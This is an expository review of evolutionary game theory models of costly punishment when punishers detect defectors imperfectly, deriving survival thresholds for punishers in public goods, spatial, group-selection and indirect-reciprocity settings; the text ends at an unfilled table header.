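# Costly punishment with imperfect detection in spatial evolutionary games: when punishers survive against defectors

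## The game, the strategies and three meanings of imperfect detection

In evolutionary game theory, costly punishment is behaviour in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to lower the payoff of someone who has not contributed to a common effort. The field studies populations in which strategies that earn more spread, by inheritance or imitation, while strategies that earn less decline. A community with enough punishers may do far better than one without them, but neighbours who contribute without punishing get the same benefit and keep the payoff that punishers give up. Two further complications are that people deal mostly with a few others near them and that shirkers often go unnoticed. It is still unclear when punishers persist under these conditions. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) treats the effectiveness of costly punishment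 as unresolved even for models in which players simply act on one another's reputations.

### The public goods game

Most of this work starts from the public goods game. G players form a group, and each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put a contribution of 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a synergy factor r > 1 and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. With G = 5 and r = 3.5, five contributors turn 5 into 17.5, and each gains 2.5 after subtracting its contribution. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

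Suppose one of the five considers holding back. Its contribution would grow to 3.5, but only a fifth of that, 0.7, would come back to it, so contributing costs it 0.3 whatever the other four do. In general, the net cost of contributing is 1 − r/G, so a player earns more by free-riding whenever r is below G. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), in a well-mixed population, where groups form at random, players who imitate those with higher payoffs all end up defecting when r is below G and all end up contributing when r is above it.

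With two players the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of conflict between private and joint interest. Its payoffs are T (for defecting against a cooperator), R (for mutual cooperation), P (for mutual defection) and S (for cooperating against a defector), and the dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Setting G = 2 and r = 1.5 gives T = 0.75, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.25, which satisfies this condition. Several models of punishment use the two-player game between neighbours instead of the group game, and the same reasoning applies to them.

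### Four strategies and their payoffs

Punishment adds to the strategies players can choose. In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) let four strategies compete and illustrated them with the Kyoto protocol on carbon emissions. A country that meets the standards is a plain cooperator, and one that also puts pressure on offenders, for instance by embargo, is a punisher. A country that ignores the standards is a defector, and one that ignores them while pressing others to comply is a punishing defector. Helbing and colleagues call the two punishing types "moralists" and "immoralists", while other researchers call them altruistic and selfish punishers.

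Take a group with nC plain cooperators, nP punishers and nD defectors. Let f be the fine, c the cost of punishing, and q the detection probability, meaning the chance that a given punisher identifies a given defector. If a punisher pays only for the defectors it identifies, the average payoffs are:

- plain cooperator: r(nC + nP)/G − 1
- punisher: r(nC + nP)/G − 1 − q·c·nD/(G − 1)
- defector: r(nC + nP)/G − q·f·nP/(G − 1)

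Dividing by G − 1 makes f the largest total fine a defector can receive in a group, which happens when everyone else is a punisher and all of them catch it. Similarly, c is the most a punisher can pay to fine others in a group, which happens when everyone else is a defector and it catches them all. A punishing defector is fined like any other defector and also pays to fine others, so with the same partners it can never earn more than an ordinary defector.

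Suppose a group of five has two punishers, one plain cooperator and two defectors, with r = 3.5, f = 1, c = 0.2 and q = 0.5. The three contributions grow to 10.5, so every member receives 2.10. The plain cooperator contributed 1 and keeps 1.10. A punisher also contributed 1 and has an even chance of paying another 0.05 for each defector, so it keeps 1.05 on average. A defector contributed nothing, but each punisher has an even chance of fining it 0.25, so it keeps 1.85 on average. If the punishers detect defectors independently, a defector has a one-in-four chance of escaping both and keeping 2.10, and a one-in-four chance of being caught by both and keeping 1.60.

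But the gap between 1.85 and 1.10 overstates the advantage of defecting, because a defector who switches to contributing also enlarges the pool. If one of the two defectors contributed instead, it would earn 2.80 − 1 = 1.80, only 0.05 less than by defecting. That difference is the net cost of contributing, 0.30, minus the expected fine, 0.25. At q = 0.6 the expected fine would equal the net cost. In a large well-mixed population, this smaller gap is the relevant one, because contributors and defectors meet the same mix of partners on average. When players copy successful neighbours, the composition of each neighbourhood also matters.

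The other comparison in the example, 1.10 against 1.05, is smaller but has caused theorists more trouble. A plain cooperator earns more than a punisher wherever there is a defector to catch, and the same where there is none. It is a second-order free-rider, contributing to the public good but not to the policing that protects it. In a well-mixed population, plain cooperators therefore displace punishers, and defectors then take over. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) describes a second difficulty, which is that punishers have trouble spreading when they are rare. A rare punisher in a population of defectors bears the cost of fining almost everyone it meets, while the defectors lose little because most of them never meet a punisher. Both difficulties arise even when punishers detect every defector they meet.

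### What "imperfect detection" can mean

The simplest failure of detection is a random miss, in which every defector has the same chance of escaping notice and no contributor is wrongly blamed. In a model by Nowak and Sigmund, which *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) adopts, a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and refuses to help it; otherwise it mistakes the defector for a cooperator and helps. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, gives a reason for allowing only this kind of error: defectors benefit from disguising what they did, and cooperators from making it visible.

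Reputations are public in Murase's model, so if a defection is mistaken for cooperation, every punisher misses it. In the example above, punishers miss defections independently. The average fine is the same in both cases, but fines vary more when punishers share their mistakes. With two punishers and q = 0.5, a defector escapes punishment entirely half the time if mistakes are shared and a quarter of the time if they are independent. This difference matters most when detection by one punisher is enough to trigger the full penalty.

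In a false accusation, a punisher mistakes a contributor for a defector, with probability e, and fines it. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, built both false accusation and missed detection into a laboratory game, where each player had a 20% chance of seeing any other player's choice reversed. Punishment took 6 points from its target. With three punishers in the group, a defector could expect to lose 14.40 points instead of 18, and a contributor 3.60 instead of nothing. The difference between those losses is what deters defection, and it fell from 18 to 10.80. In the notation used here, the deterrent shrinks from f·nP/(G − 1) to (q − e)·f·nP/(G − 1), so a rise in e weakens it as much as an equal fall in q. False accusation also makes punishers worse off, since they pay to punish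 innocent targets and fine one another.

Imperfect detection differs from antisocial punishment, the deliberate fining of contributors, which experimenters also observe. It also differs from a failure to act, in which a player means to cooperate but does not, for example because they lack resources. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) treats this case separately. A punisher who fines such a player has correctly seen that they did not cooperate.

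In a third kind of model, some defectors hide better than others. *Selfish punishment with avoiding mechanism* (Cui and Wu, 2014) was inspired by the thief who cries "stop thief", a defector who punishes other defectors. In its lattice version of the prisoner's dilemma, each punisher picks one target at random from the neighbours who did not cooperate. An ordinary defector escapes a punisher only if that punisher picks someone else. A punishing defector can also escape after being picked, unless the punisher identifies it, which happens with a set probability; the paper shows results for 0.2 and 0.8. Lowering this probability favours punishing defectors, who fine other defectors, over ordinary ones. We can therefore learn little from this model about what happens when every defector becomes harder to detect.

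### Who pays for looking

In the formulas above, as in Cui and Wu, a punisher bears a cost only for the defectors it catches. Under that rule q multiplies both the fine and the cost, so imperfect detection weakens punishment but also lowers its cost. On average, a punisher who catches half the defectors with f = 1 and c = 0.2 is in the same position as one who catches them all with f = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

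Imperfect detection does not necessarily reduce the punisher's cost. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, a player who tries to exclude defectors from the shared benefits bears a cost for every defector in the group, even though the attempt succeeds only with some probability. A punisher who bears a cost for each attempt likewise incurs the full c however many defectors escape, so at q = 0.5 each unit of cost imposes half as much fine as it would with perfect detection.

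Monitoring may also have a cost. In *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, some players pay a permanent fee to observe the rest of their group, so that they can count the committed punishers before joining in. Pool punishment, in which players pay into a fund that finances something like a police force, also has a permanent cost. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), each pool punisher pays whether or not there is anyone to punish.

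The table applies these rules to the same group of five, with an illustrative watching fee of 0.1 and a false accusation probability of 0.1.

| Rule | Plain cooperator | Punisher | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers see every defector (q = 1) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| q = 0.5, payment per catch | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.85 |
| q = 0.5, payment per attempt | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| q = 0.5, payment per catch plus watching fee | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
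| q = 0.5, payment per catch, e = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.015 | 1.85 |

The watching fee does more harm than the figure of 0.95 suggests. Under the other two ways of charging, a punisher in a group without defectors earns the same as a plain cooperator, as long as nobody makes false accusations. With the fee, the punisher earns less, so punishers decline even when everyone cooperates. Sasaki and Uchida conclude that in their model, if monitoring costs something, plain cooperators beat the players who exclude others, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

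Papers scale fines and costs differently, so their values are not always directly comparable. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) distinguishes "weak" punishment, where the fine f and cost c for each punisher–defector pair are divided by G − 1, with G the group size, from "hard" punishment, where f and c apply in full. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) also applies them in full. In groups of five, a fine of 1 under the hard convention equals a fine of 4 under the weak one.

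### The lattice and the imitation rule

In spatial models, players interact with fixed neighbours instead of meeting at random. They usually occupy an L × L square lattice whose edges wrap round, so nobody sits at a border. Each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on them. It plays the public goods game in all five groups with the same strategy and adds up the payoffs. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) still uses this arrangement unchanged.

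Because the groups overlap, a player's payoff depends on twelve others, though not equally. A punisher directly or diagonally next to a defector shares two groups with it and so has two chances to fine it. A punisher two steps away in a straight line shares only one group with it, and one further away cannot fine it. The fines on defectors therefore depend on whether punishers stand together or apart, even when the number of punishers stays the same.

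Strategies spread by imitation. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) select a random player x and a random neighbour y, work out their total payoffs Px and Py, and let y adopt x's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(Py − Px)/K]).

If the two earn the same, W is one half. K measures noise, or how readily players copy someone who earns less. As K approaches 0, players copy only those who earn more, and as it grows very large, they copy at random. At K = 0.5, the usual choice, y copies a neighbour who earns 1 more with probability 0.88 and one who earns 1 less with probability 0.12. A lead of 0.05, the size of the plain cooperator's edge in the worked group, raises the probability only to 0.525. At K = 0.1, which Cui and Wu use, the same lead gives 0.62, so small differences in the cost of punishing have more effect.

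Because W is not linear in payoff, a simulation that draws each detection at random may not give quite the same result as one that charges every defector the average fine.

### What it means to survive

In one Monte Carlo step, the unit of time in these simulations, each player has on average one chance to change strategy. Researchers run the simulation until the strategies' shares stop drifting, then average them over a further long period. A strategy survives if its share settles above zero.

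That definition needs care on a finite grid, because imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out by chance. Once all players hold the same strategy, the grid is in an absorbing state, meaning it can no longer change. Any finite system with such a state eventually reaches it, as *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (2025) explains, although the wait often grows exponentially with the system's size. The practical test is to enlarge the grid until the strategies' shares no longer depend on its size.

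Small grids can give misleading results. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc simulated pool punishment with one set of parameters on a grid of side 390. From a random start, punishers took over the whole grid. From a start with large blocks of each strategy, all three strategies persisted in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. When the researchers placed the two outcomes side by side, the three-strategy pattern invaded the punishers. A random start reliably produces this pattern only on grids of side greater than 1,500, or over two million players.

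Simulations also need long runs because, once the last defector has gone, plain cooperators and peer punishers earn identical payoffs. Copying between them becomes random, and patches of the two merge extremely slowly. Helbing and colleagues needed up to ten million iterations on a grid of side 400 for their four-strategy model. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó take a shortcut. Because even a very rare supply of new defectors gives punishers the advantage, they label such regions of the phase diagram (the map of surviving strategies at each fine and cost) as punishers only. Cui and Wu instead let every player switch strategy at random with probability 0.01 at each step. No strategy fully disappears from their grid, so a share of about one percent may reflect only this random switching.

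## Algebra for populations where anyone may meet anyone

In a large well-mixed population, every player faces the same mix of partners on average, so simple algebra shows when punishers earn more than defectors. The thresholds below that contain the detection probability q or the false accusation probability e are derived here from the game's payoffs, not taken from published results. Several papers give the threshold for punishers who detect every defector, which provides a check on the derived thresholds.

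### Punishers against defectors

Suppose first that the population holds only punishers and defectors, and let z be the punishers' share. Let d = 1 − r/G be the net cost of contributing. A player's G − 1 partners include (G − 1)z punishers on average, and each of them takes f/(G − 1) from a defector it catches, so the group size cancels. Both strategies also collect the same return on their partners' contributions, which drops out of the comparison. The remaining payoffs are

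- punisher: −d − q·c·(1 − z)
- defector: −q·f·z

and the punisher earns more whenever z exceeds

z* = (d + qc) / [q(f + c)].

Punishers take over the population if they start above this share and die out if they start below it. The threshold is below 1 only if qf > d, which means that a lone defector among punishers must expect to lose more in fines than it saves by not contributing. The punishment cost c does not affect this condition, because punishers incur almost none of it when there is almost nobody to fine.

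With r = 3.5 and G = 5, contributing has a net cost of 0.3. If f = 1 and c = 0.2, punishers must make up 0.42 of the population to do as well as defectors when they detect every defector, and 0.67 when they detect half. At q = 0.3 this threshold reaches 1. A lone defector among punishers then does as well as they do, so punishers cannot resist defectors even when they start as the whole population.

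The threshold is also the sum of two parts, c/(f + c) and d/[q(f + c)], and only the second depends on detection. In the example the first part is 0.17 and the second is 0.25/q. The same loss of detection therefore raises the threshold more when detection is already poor. Going from q = 1 to 0.9 raises it by 0.03, while going from 0.4 to 0.3 raises it by 0.21. Heavier fines can make up for missed defectors. Doubling f to 2 at q = 0.5, with c unchanged, lowers the threshold to 0.36, which is below its value with perfect detection and the smaller fine. Only average payoffs matter here, so the threshold is the same whether punishers miss defectors independently or all make the same mistake.

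Rare punishers cannot spread at any detection probability. Where nearly everyone defects, defectors earn 0 on average and a rare punisher earns −d − qc, which is −0.4 at q = 0.5. Better detection lowers this further, to −0.5 at q = 1, because the punisher pays to fine more people. Even a punisher who caught nobody would lose the 0.3 it costs to contribute, so the threshold cannot fall to zero as long as r is below G. This argument assumes that punishers act alone and regardless of circumstances. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) instead models punishers who act together against free-riders, and only when this is cost-effective.

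### Attempts, watching fees and false accusations

If a punisher pays for every attempt, including the failed ones, its payoff becomes −d − c(1 − z) and the threshold becomes

z* = (d + c) / (qf + c).

If failed attempts also carry a cost, the threshold at q = 0.5 is 0.71 instead of 0.67. The difference is modest, and the condition for a threshold below 1 is still qf > d, because in a population of punishers there is nobody to fine. The added cost makes it harder for punishers to take over but does not change the minimum detection rate they need to resist defectors once established.

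A permanent watching fee w is different because punishers keep paying it even after they have taken over the population. It raises the threshold to (d + w + qc)/[q(f + c)] and tightens the condition to qf > d + w. With a fee of 0.1, punishers in the example need to catch more than 40% of defectors instead of 30%.

False accusations also remain when the defectors have gone. In a population of punishers and defectors the contributors are all punishers, so with a false accusation probability of e a punisher now expects to lose e·f·z in undeserved fines and to spend e·c·z on fining others who did nothing wrong. Adding these losses to its payoff gives

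z* = (d + qc) / [(q − e)(f + c)].

This is below 1 only if (q − e)f > d + ec. With e = 0.1 in the example, q must exceed 0.42.

| Detection probability q | Payment per catch | Payment per attempt | Per catch, watching fee 0.1 | Per catch, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1 | none |
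| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | none | none |

Each entry is the share of the population that punishers must exceed to beat defectors, with r = 3.5, G = 5, f = 1 and c = 0.2. An entry of 1 means that punishers only break even with a lone defector, and "none" means that they lose to defectors at any share.

### The published thresholds

With certain detection and no false accusations, every version of the threshold without a fee reduces to (d + c)/(f + c). Sasaki and Uchida write it as 1 − [(n − 1)β − σ]/[(n − 1)(β + γ)], where n is the group size, σ is the net cost of contributing, and β and γ are the fine and the cost per pair. Substituting f for (n − 1)β, c for (n − 1)γ and d for σ gives (d + c)/(f + c).

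Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, reach the same result by drawing groups at random and averaging over all possible compositions. Their fines scale with the proportion of punishers in the whole group, including the target. Multiplying their values by (G − 1)/G converts them to f and c, and the formula becomes (d + c)/(f + c).

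A third check, on the watching fee, uses the two-player game in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024), where a punisher pays both a fixed cost and a cost per defector. Setting the payoffs of punishers and defectors equal gives (d + w + c)/(f + c), as above with q = 1. For the case without a fixed cost, one of the equilibria listed in the paper omits the cost per defector and is d/f in this notation. That does not follow from the paper's own payoffs, which give (d + c)/(f + c).

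The nearest published precedent for payoffs under imperfect detection is in *Stochastic evolutionary voluntary public goods game with punishment* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2017). In that model, a punisher fines each defector with some probability, which multiplies both the fine and the punisher's cost. The probability represents punishers acting at random, not defectors escaping notice, but the average payoffs have the same form as when punishers pay only for the defectors they catch.

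### How plain cooperators wear punishers down

Exceeding the threshold z* does not protect punishers against plain cooperators. Let x, y and z be the shares of plain cooperators, defectors and punishers. When y = 0 and nobody makes false accusations, plain cooperators and punishers earn the same, so any mixture of the two can persist. Such a mixture can repel a few defectors only if z > d/(qf). In the example, this bound is 0.3 with perfect detection and 0.6 at q = 0.5. Sasaki and Uchida find the same boundary, d/f, for perfect detection.

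Whenever defectors are present, a punisher earns q·c·y less than a plain cooperator. The ratio of punishers to plain cooperators therefore falls each time defectors return, even if the population drives them out again. Sasaki and Uchida describe how repeated small incursions push the mixture across the boundary, after which defectors take over.

Missed detection has two opposite effects on this erosion if punishers pay per catch. They pay less for each defector in the population, but the defectors take longer to die out. A derivation from the same payoffs shows that the second effect is larger. Suppose a small share y₀ of defectors enters a population in which punishers have share z. The defectors decline at rate qfz − d, and by the time they have gone, the logarithm of the ratio of punishers to plain cooperators has fallen by about

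c·y₀ / (fz − d/q).

With 90% punishers, an incursion reduces their share twice as much at q = 0.5 as at q = 1. If the incursion is 1% of the population, they lose about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.03. These losses are so small that only a great many incursions would substantially reduce the punishers' share, but at q = 0.5 a smaller reduction is enough to make defection advantageous. If punishers bear a cost for each attempt, the loss at q = 0.5 is four times as large as with perfect detection.

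False accusations break the tie between punishers and plain cooperators in a population where everyone contributes. Both suffer the same undeserved fines, but a punisher with e = 0.1 also spends 0.02 on fining innocent players. Plain cooperators therefore gain on punishers. The same happens when punishers pay a watching fee.

Powers and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 500, where each individual had a 1% chance of changing strategy at random in every generation. The population started with only punishers, but cooperators who did not punish rose towards half of it. Punishment then became too rare to deter defection, and cooperation collapsed.

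These calculations assume an infinite population in which every player meets the average mix of strategies. They cannot describe clusters, where a punisher may be surrounded mostly by other punishers even when punishers are rare overall. They also leave out chance, so a mixture of plain cooperators and punishers stays constant in the equations, whereas in a finite population it drifts, sometimes until only one strategy remains.

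### Letting players stay out

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) needed a finite population in *Via Freedom to Coercion* because the equations for an infinite one give no firm answer once players may refuse to take part. Groups of five are drawn from a well-mixed population of 100, and each member can play a public goods game with r = 3 or take a safe income of 1. Each punisher fines each defector 1 at a cost of 0.3. These amounts apply in full to each punisher-defector pair, so f = 4 and c = 1.2 in the notation used here. They then calculated how the population would divide its time between strategies if players very rarely switched at random.

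When everyone had to play, the population spent practically all its time with defectors only, even though the fine was severe. By the formula above, punishers needed a share of only 0.31 to beat defectors, and a detection probability just above 0.1 would have been enough to hold off a lone defector. Defectors took over because plain cooperators first replaced the punishers. A single plain cooperator replaced a whole population of punishers with probability 0.01, the value expected from chance alone among 100 equally successful players. A single defector then replaced the plain cooperators with probability 0.08, after which the population almost never returned to cooperation.

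Punishers can return to a population of defectors if players may stay out of the game. Defectors earn nothing from playing each other, so a player who stays out and takes the safe income does better, and a single such player took over with probability 0.25. When most people stay out, the few who play form small groups, where contributing benefits the contributor and there are few defectors to fine. A single punisher could take over from there with probability 0.07. Under these rules the population spent 72% of its time with punishers, 14% with plain cooperators, 9% with nobody taking part and 5% with defectors. Punishers were still displaced from time to time, but they could now return. If they also fined the players who stayed out, their share of the time fell to 40%, because this blocked part of their route back.

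Hauert and colleagues report that punishers can also do well in the compulsory game if players switch strategy at random often enough, and attribute this to a steady supply of defectors that keeps punishers active. This seems at odds with the erosion described above. A punisher never earns more than a plain cooperator in a well-mixed population, so higher payoffs cannot explain the punishers' success. Random switching presumably sustains them by continually creating new punishers.

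Punishers in this model fine every defector. Quan and colleagues studied much weaker punishment, with 20 players in groups of four, where a punisher fined each defector with probability 0.1. A fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3, again applied in full, give f = 3 and qf = 0.3, so in a large population punishers could resist defectors only if r exceeded 2.8. The simulations fit this reasonably well. The population was likely to end up as contributors, with or without punishers among them, only when r was large and the income from staying out was not too small. When r was large and the outside income was small, everyone defected. Volunteering lets punishers return after a collapse, but they still have to catch enough defectors once they return.

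The result may also depend on which strategies a modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, restate the volunteering model and argue that strategy sets chosen by hand can misrepresent the conditions for cooperation. They ask whether a model meant to explain why defectors are punished should also let players punish cooperators from the start. Hauert and colleagues include no strategy that punishes cooperators, and Powers and colleagues cite models in which such punishment prevents punishers and cooperation from evolving.

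### Competition between groups

In 2003, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson proposed another way for punishers to survive. In their simulations, players mostly copy others in their own group, but groups also compete, and a group with more contributors is more likely to replace its rival. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, rebuilt the model with 128 groups, one starting with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. Contributing cost 0.2, fining a whole group of defectors cost 0.2, and a defector surrounded by punishers lost 0.8. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.4 inside a group. The threshold would rise to 0.6 at q = 0.5, and at q = 0.25 punishers could no longer hold off defectors.

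Even weak competition between groups can save punishers, because their disadvantage is small once they are common. Contributors in this model mistakenly fail to contribute 2% of the time, so in a group of contributors a punisher's payoff is about 0.004 lower than a plain cooperator's, while a defector saves 0.2. Missed detection would reduce the 0.004 further. A fixed cost does not shrink in this way, and Cooney notes that punishment was harder to sustain in simulations by Boyd and his co-authors when punishers had a fixed cost whatever their group was like. For group competition, whether watching has a fixed cost therefore probably matters more than whether punishers sometimes miss a defector.

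Cooney replaced the simulations with a differential equation for the distribution of punishers across infinitely many large groups. Selection among individuals moves each group towards all punishers or all defectors, depending on which side of the threshold it lies, while contests multiply the more successful groups. Many of the results agree with the earlier simulations. When contests depend on average payoff, however, strengthening punishment can lower the population's long-run payoff over a middle range before raising it again. A higher cost of punishing can even increase the long-run share of punishers, although the average payoff falls.

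Dividing a population into groups can also favour punishment of contributors instead of defectors. Powers and colleagues added players who contribute nothing and fine contributors. They set the benefit of a contribution, shared by the group, to 0.9 and its cost to 0.1. Without punishment, cooperation won in randomly formed groups of fewer than nine. When contributors could fine defectors but could not be fined themselves, cooperation survived in groups of up to about 13. When only defectors could punish, it survived only in groups smaller than seven. With both kinds of punishment and all four strategies equally common at the start, the two effects cancelled and the limit was again nine.

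The threshold is again the reason. In a large group of only punishers and ordinary defectors, punishers needed a share of 1/3. Against defectors who fined contributors, the paper's formula gives 7/12. (The paper's text has 5/12, which is the opponents' share at that point.) Punishers did better when groups lasted longer, because groups past the threshold had more time to grow, but the benefit was smaller when defectors could punish too.

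Shin and colleagues found that volunteering and group competition often do not reinforce each other. In groups of 20 to 60, allowing players to stay out tended to reduce cooperation whatever they earned outside. In groups of 80 to 120, it increased cooperation, but only if the outside payoff was between about 0.8 and 1.0. For comparison, a contributor earns 0.8 in a group of defectors and 1.3 in a group of contributors. Above that range of outside payoffs, so many players left that cooperation fell sharply.

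### Exclusion, institutions and inspection

Other escapes change what punishment does or who bears its cost. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, excluders bar defectors from the shared benefits. This raises everyone else's share, including the excluder's, so excluding can recover its own cost. It also works with very poor detection. With r = 3.5 and G = 5, a defector who slips past all four of its partners collects 2.8, while an excluder in a group without defectors earns 2.5. If each excluder succeeds independently with probability q, the defector slips past with probability (1 − q)⁴, and by Sasaki and Uchida's condition defecting gains nothing on average once q exceeds about 0.03. Fines of 1 in the same game needed q above 0.3. Exclusion needs less detection because it takes the defector's whole share and one success is enough. If excluders all made the same mistakes, q would have to exceed about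 0.11.

Peer punishers cannot tell a plain cooperator from a punisher when there is nobody to punish, but an institution can punish plain cooperators because a player who has not paid into a common fund is easy to identify at any time. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) models a fund that exists only if a minimum number of punishers support it, and that fines both defectors and plain cooperators. A population of punishers is stable if each one's share of the fund's cost is below the fine on plain cooperators, and if that share plus the cost of contributing is below the fine on defectors. If the fund missed some offenders, q would multiply both fines, and the smaller fine, on plain cooperators, could easily be the first to become too small to keep the punishers stable. A population of defectors also remains stable here, so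 the punishers still have to be numerous at the start.

An external inspector removes the second-order problem because no player gives up payoff to punish others. Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, model people who draw on a shared resource that regrows. Cooperators take their allotted amount, which shrinks as the resource does, and defectors take 1 + α times as much. An inspector catches each defector with probability p and fines them β. Only the product pβ matters, so doubling the fine exactly offsets halving the detection probability. The deterrent is equally strong however many cooperators there are, so cooperation can spread from rarity, which peer punishment cannot do.

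If the resource regrows fast enough to support a population of cooperators, cooperation becomes universal when

pβ > b·α·(1 − e_c/g),

where b is the largest amount a cooperator may take, g is the growth rate of the resource and e_c is the rate at which cooperators alone would draw it down. The right-hand side is what a defector gains by overusing the resource at the level where cooperators would leave it, so the condition plays the same part as qf > d. In one of the authors' examples b, α, β and e_c are all 0.5 and g is 0.6, which puts the threshold at 0.042. An inspector who catches half the defectors is far above it, and everyone cooperates. One who catches 5% is below it. Solving the equations for that case gives 84% cooperators and a resource at 10% of its capacity, compared with 17% under full cooperation.

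With g = 0.3, the allotted amounts alone exceed what the resource can replace, so it runs out even though inspection and fines bring every player to cooperate.

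## Algebra for models in which a player's past acts are known

Plain cooperators do better than punishers in the public goods game partly because nobody treats the two differently. If people remember how others behaved and act on it, a player who leaves the punishing to others may be worse off. Models of indirect reciprocity describe such populations. For example, Ann helps Bob, and later Carol helps Ann because Ann has a good reputation. A social norm determines which acts earn a good reputation and how people treat those with a bad one.

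Under the simplest norm, image scoring, helping earns a good reputation and refusing to help earns a bad one, so a player who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help when they meant to. More robust norms also consider the recipient's reputation. The best known are the "leading eight", and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* lists the principles they share. Good players help each other, and a player who refuses to help a good player becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one.

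### The game and its norms

Murase models an infinitely large population in which players meet in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. Helping costs the donor h and gives the recipient b, where b > h. Refusing to help changes neither payoff. Punishing costs the donor c and takes f from the recipient. Everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. After each meeting, the donor gets a new reputation that depends on what the donor did and on the recipient's reputation, but not on the donor's old one.

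Two kinds of norm can support cooperation here. Under both, donors help good recipients and become bad if they refuse. Under a refusing norm, donors don't help bad recipients. Under a punishing norm, donors punish bad recipients. In the version of the punishing norm that works most widely, a donor who does anything else to a bad recipient becomes bad. Universal defection is stable under any norm, because nobody gains from a good reputation if nobody helps.

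### When a defection passes for help

The detection probability q is now the chance that the population recognises a refusal to help. Otherwise it takes the refusal for help.

Between one turn as donor and the next, a player is a recipient once on average, so a reputation matters for one meeting. Under a refusing norm, a good recipient gets b and a bad one gets nothing. A donor who refuses to help a good recipient therefore saves h but loses b with probability q, and helping pays if

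qb > h.

Under a punishing norm, a bad recipient forgoes b and also loses f. Helping then pays if

q(b + f) > h.

With b = 3, h = 1, f = 2 and c = 1, a refusing norm requires players to recognise more than 1/3 of defections, while a punishing norm requires more than 1/5. If players fined defectors but still helped them, the condition would be qf > h, and they would need to recognise more than 1/2.

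Donors must also be willing to punish. One who spares a bad recipient saves c and becomes bad, which costs b + f at the next meeting, so punishing pays if

b + f > c.

The detection probability does not appear in this condition. Under the punishing norm, helping a bad recipient is as wrong as ignoring one, so a donor who does nothing gets a bad reputation even if observers think it helped. This is how the model deals with second-order free-riders. This solution depends on observers never mistaking inaction for punishment, an error that Murase does not consider. Under a more forgiving norm, which lets donors help bad recipients without penalty, inaction mistaken for help keeps the donor's reputation good, so punishing is worthwhile only if q(b + f) > c.

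*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* gives a single condition for this kind of error, q(b + f) > max(h, c). This agrees with Murase's conditions when punishing costs no more than helping, as in the example. Otherwise it is stricter than the paper's own payoffs require. If the cost of punishing, c, rose to 2, the required q would be 2/5, more than the 1/3 needed without punishment, while under Murase's conditions it would stay at 1/5.

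Punishment also barely reduces the population's average payoff in this model. When everyone follows the norm and mistakes of other kinds are very rare, everyone helps, so there are no defections to miss or punish. Players earn b − h = 2 under either norm. A heavier fine therefore has almost no effect on payoffs, and raising f to 7 lowers the required q to 1/10.

### When innocent players get a bad reputation

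An earlier, well-known result points the other way. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, checked every combination of 64 norms and nine ways of acting on reputations to find which were stable and which of the stable ones gave the highest average payoff. In their model the population sees every act correctly but sometimes assigns the wrong reputation, with the same probability μ whether the donor behaved well or badly. They measure accuracy by s = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 when reputations are always right and 0 when they are random.

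In the notation used here, the detection probability is q = 1 − μ, the false accusation probability is e = μ, and s = q − e. The stability conditions are the familiar sb > h for a refusing norm and s(b + f) > max(h, c) for a punishing one. Punishment thus widens the range of conditions in which cooperation is stable, as in Murase's model.

Payoffs are where the models part. A share μ of the population always has a bad reputation, mostly through no fault of its own, and under a punishing norm each bad recipient loses f while a donor pays c. The average payoff for one turn in each role is

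(1 − μ)(b − h) − μ(c + f),

which can fall below the zero that everyone would earn by defecting. The table uses the example from the 2009 paper, in which b = 2, h = 1 and c = 0.5, and varies the fine. A refusing norm is stable above 0.50 in every row. Since it never pays less than a punishing norm, punishment can only be the best choice below that value.

| Fine f | Punishing norm stable above | Best choice if defections pass for help (range of q) | Best choice if reputations are wrong (range of s) |
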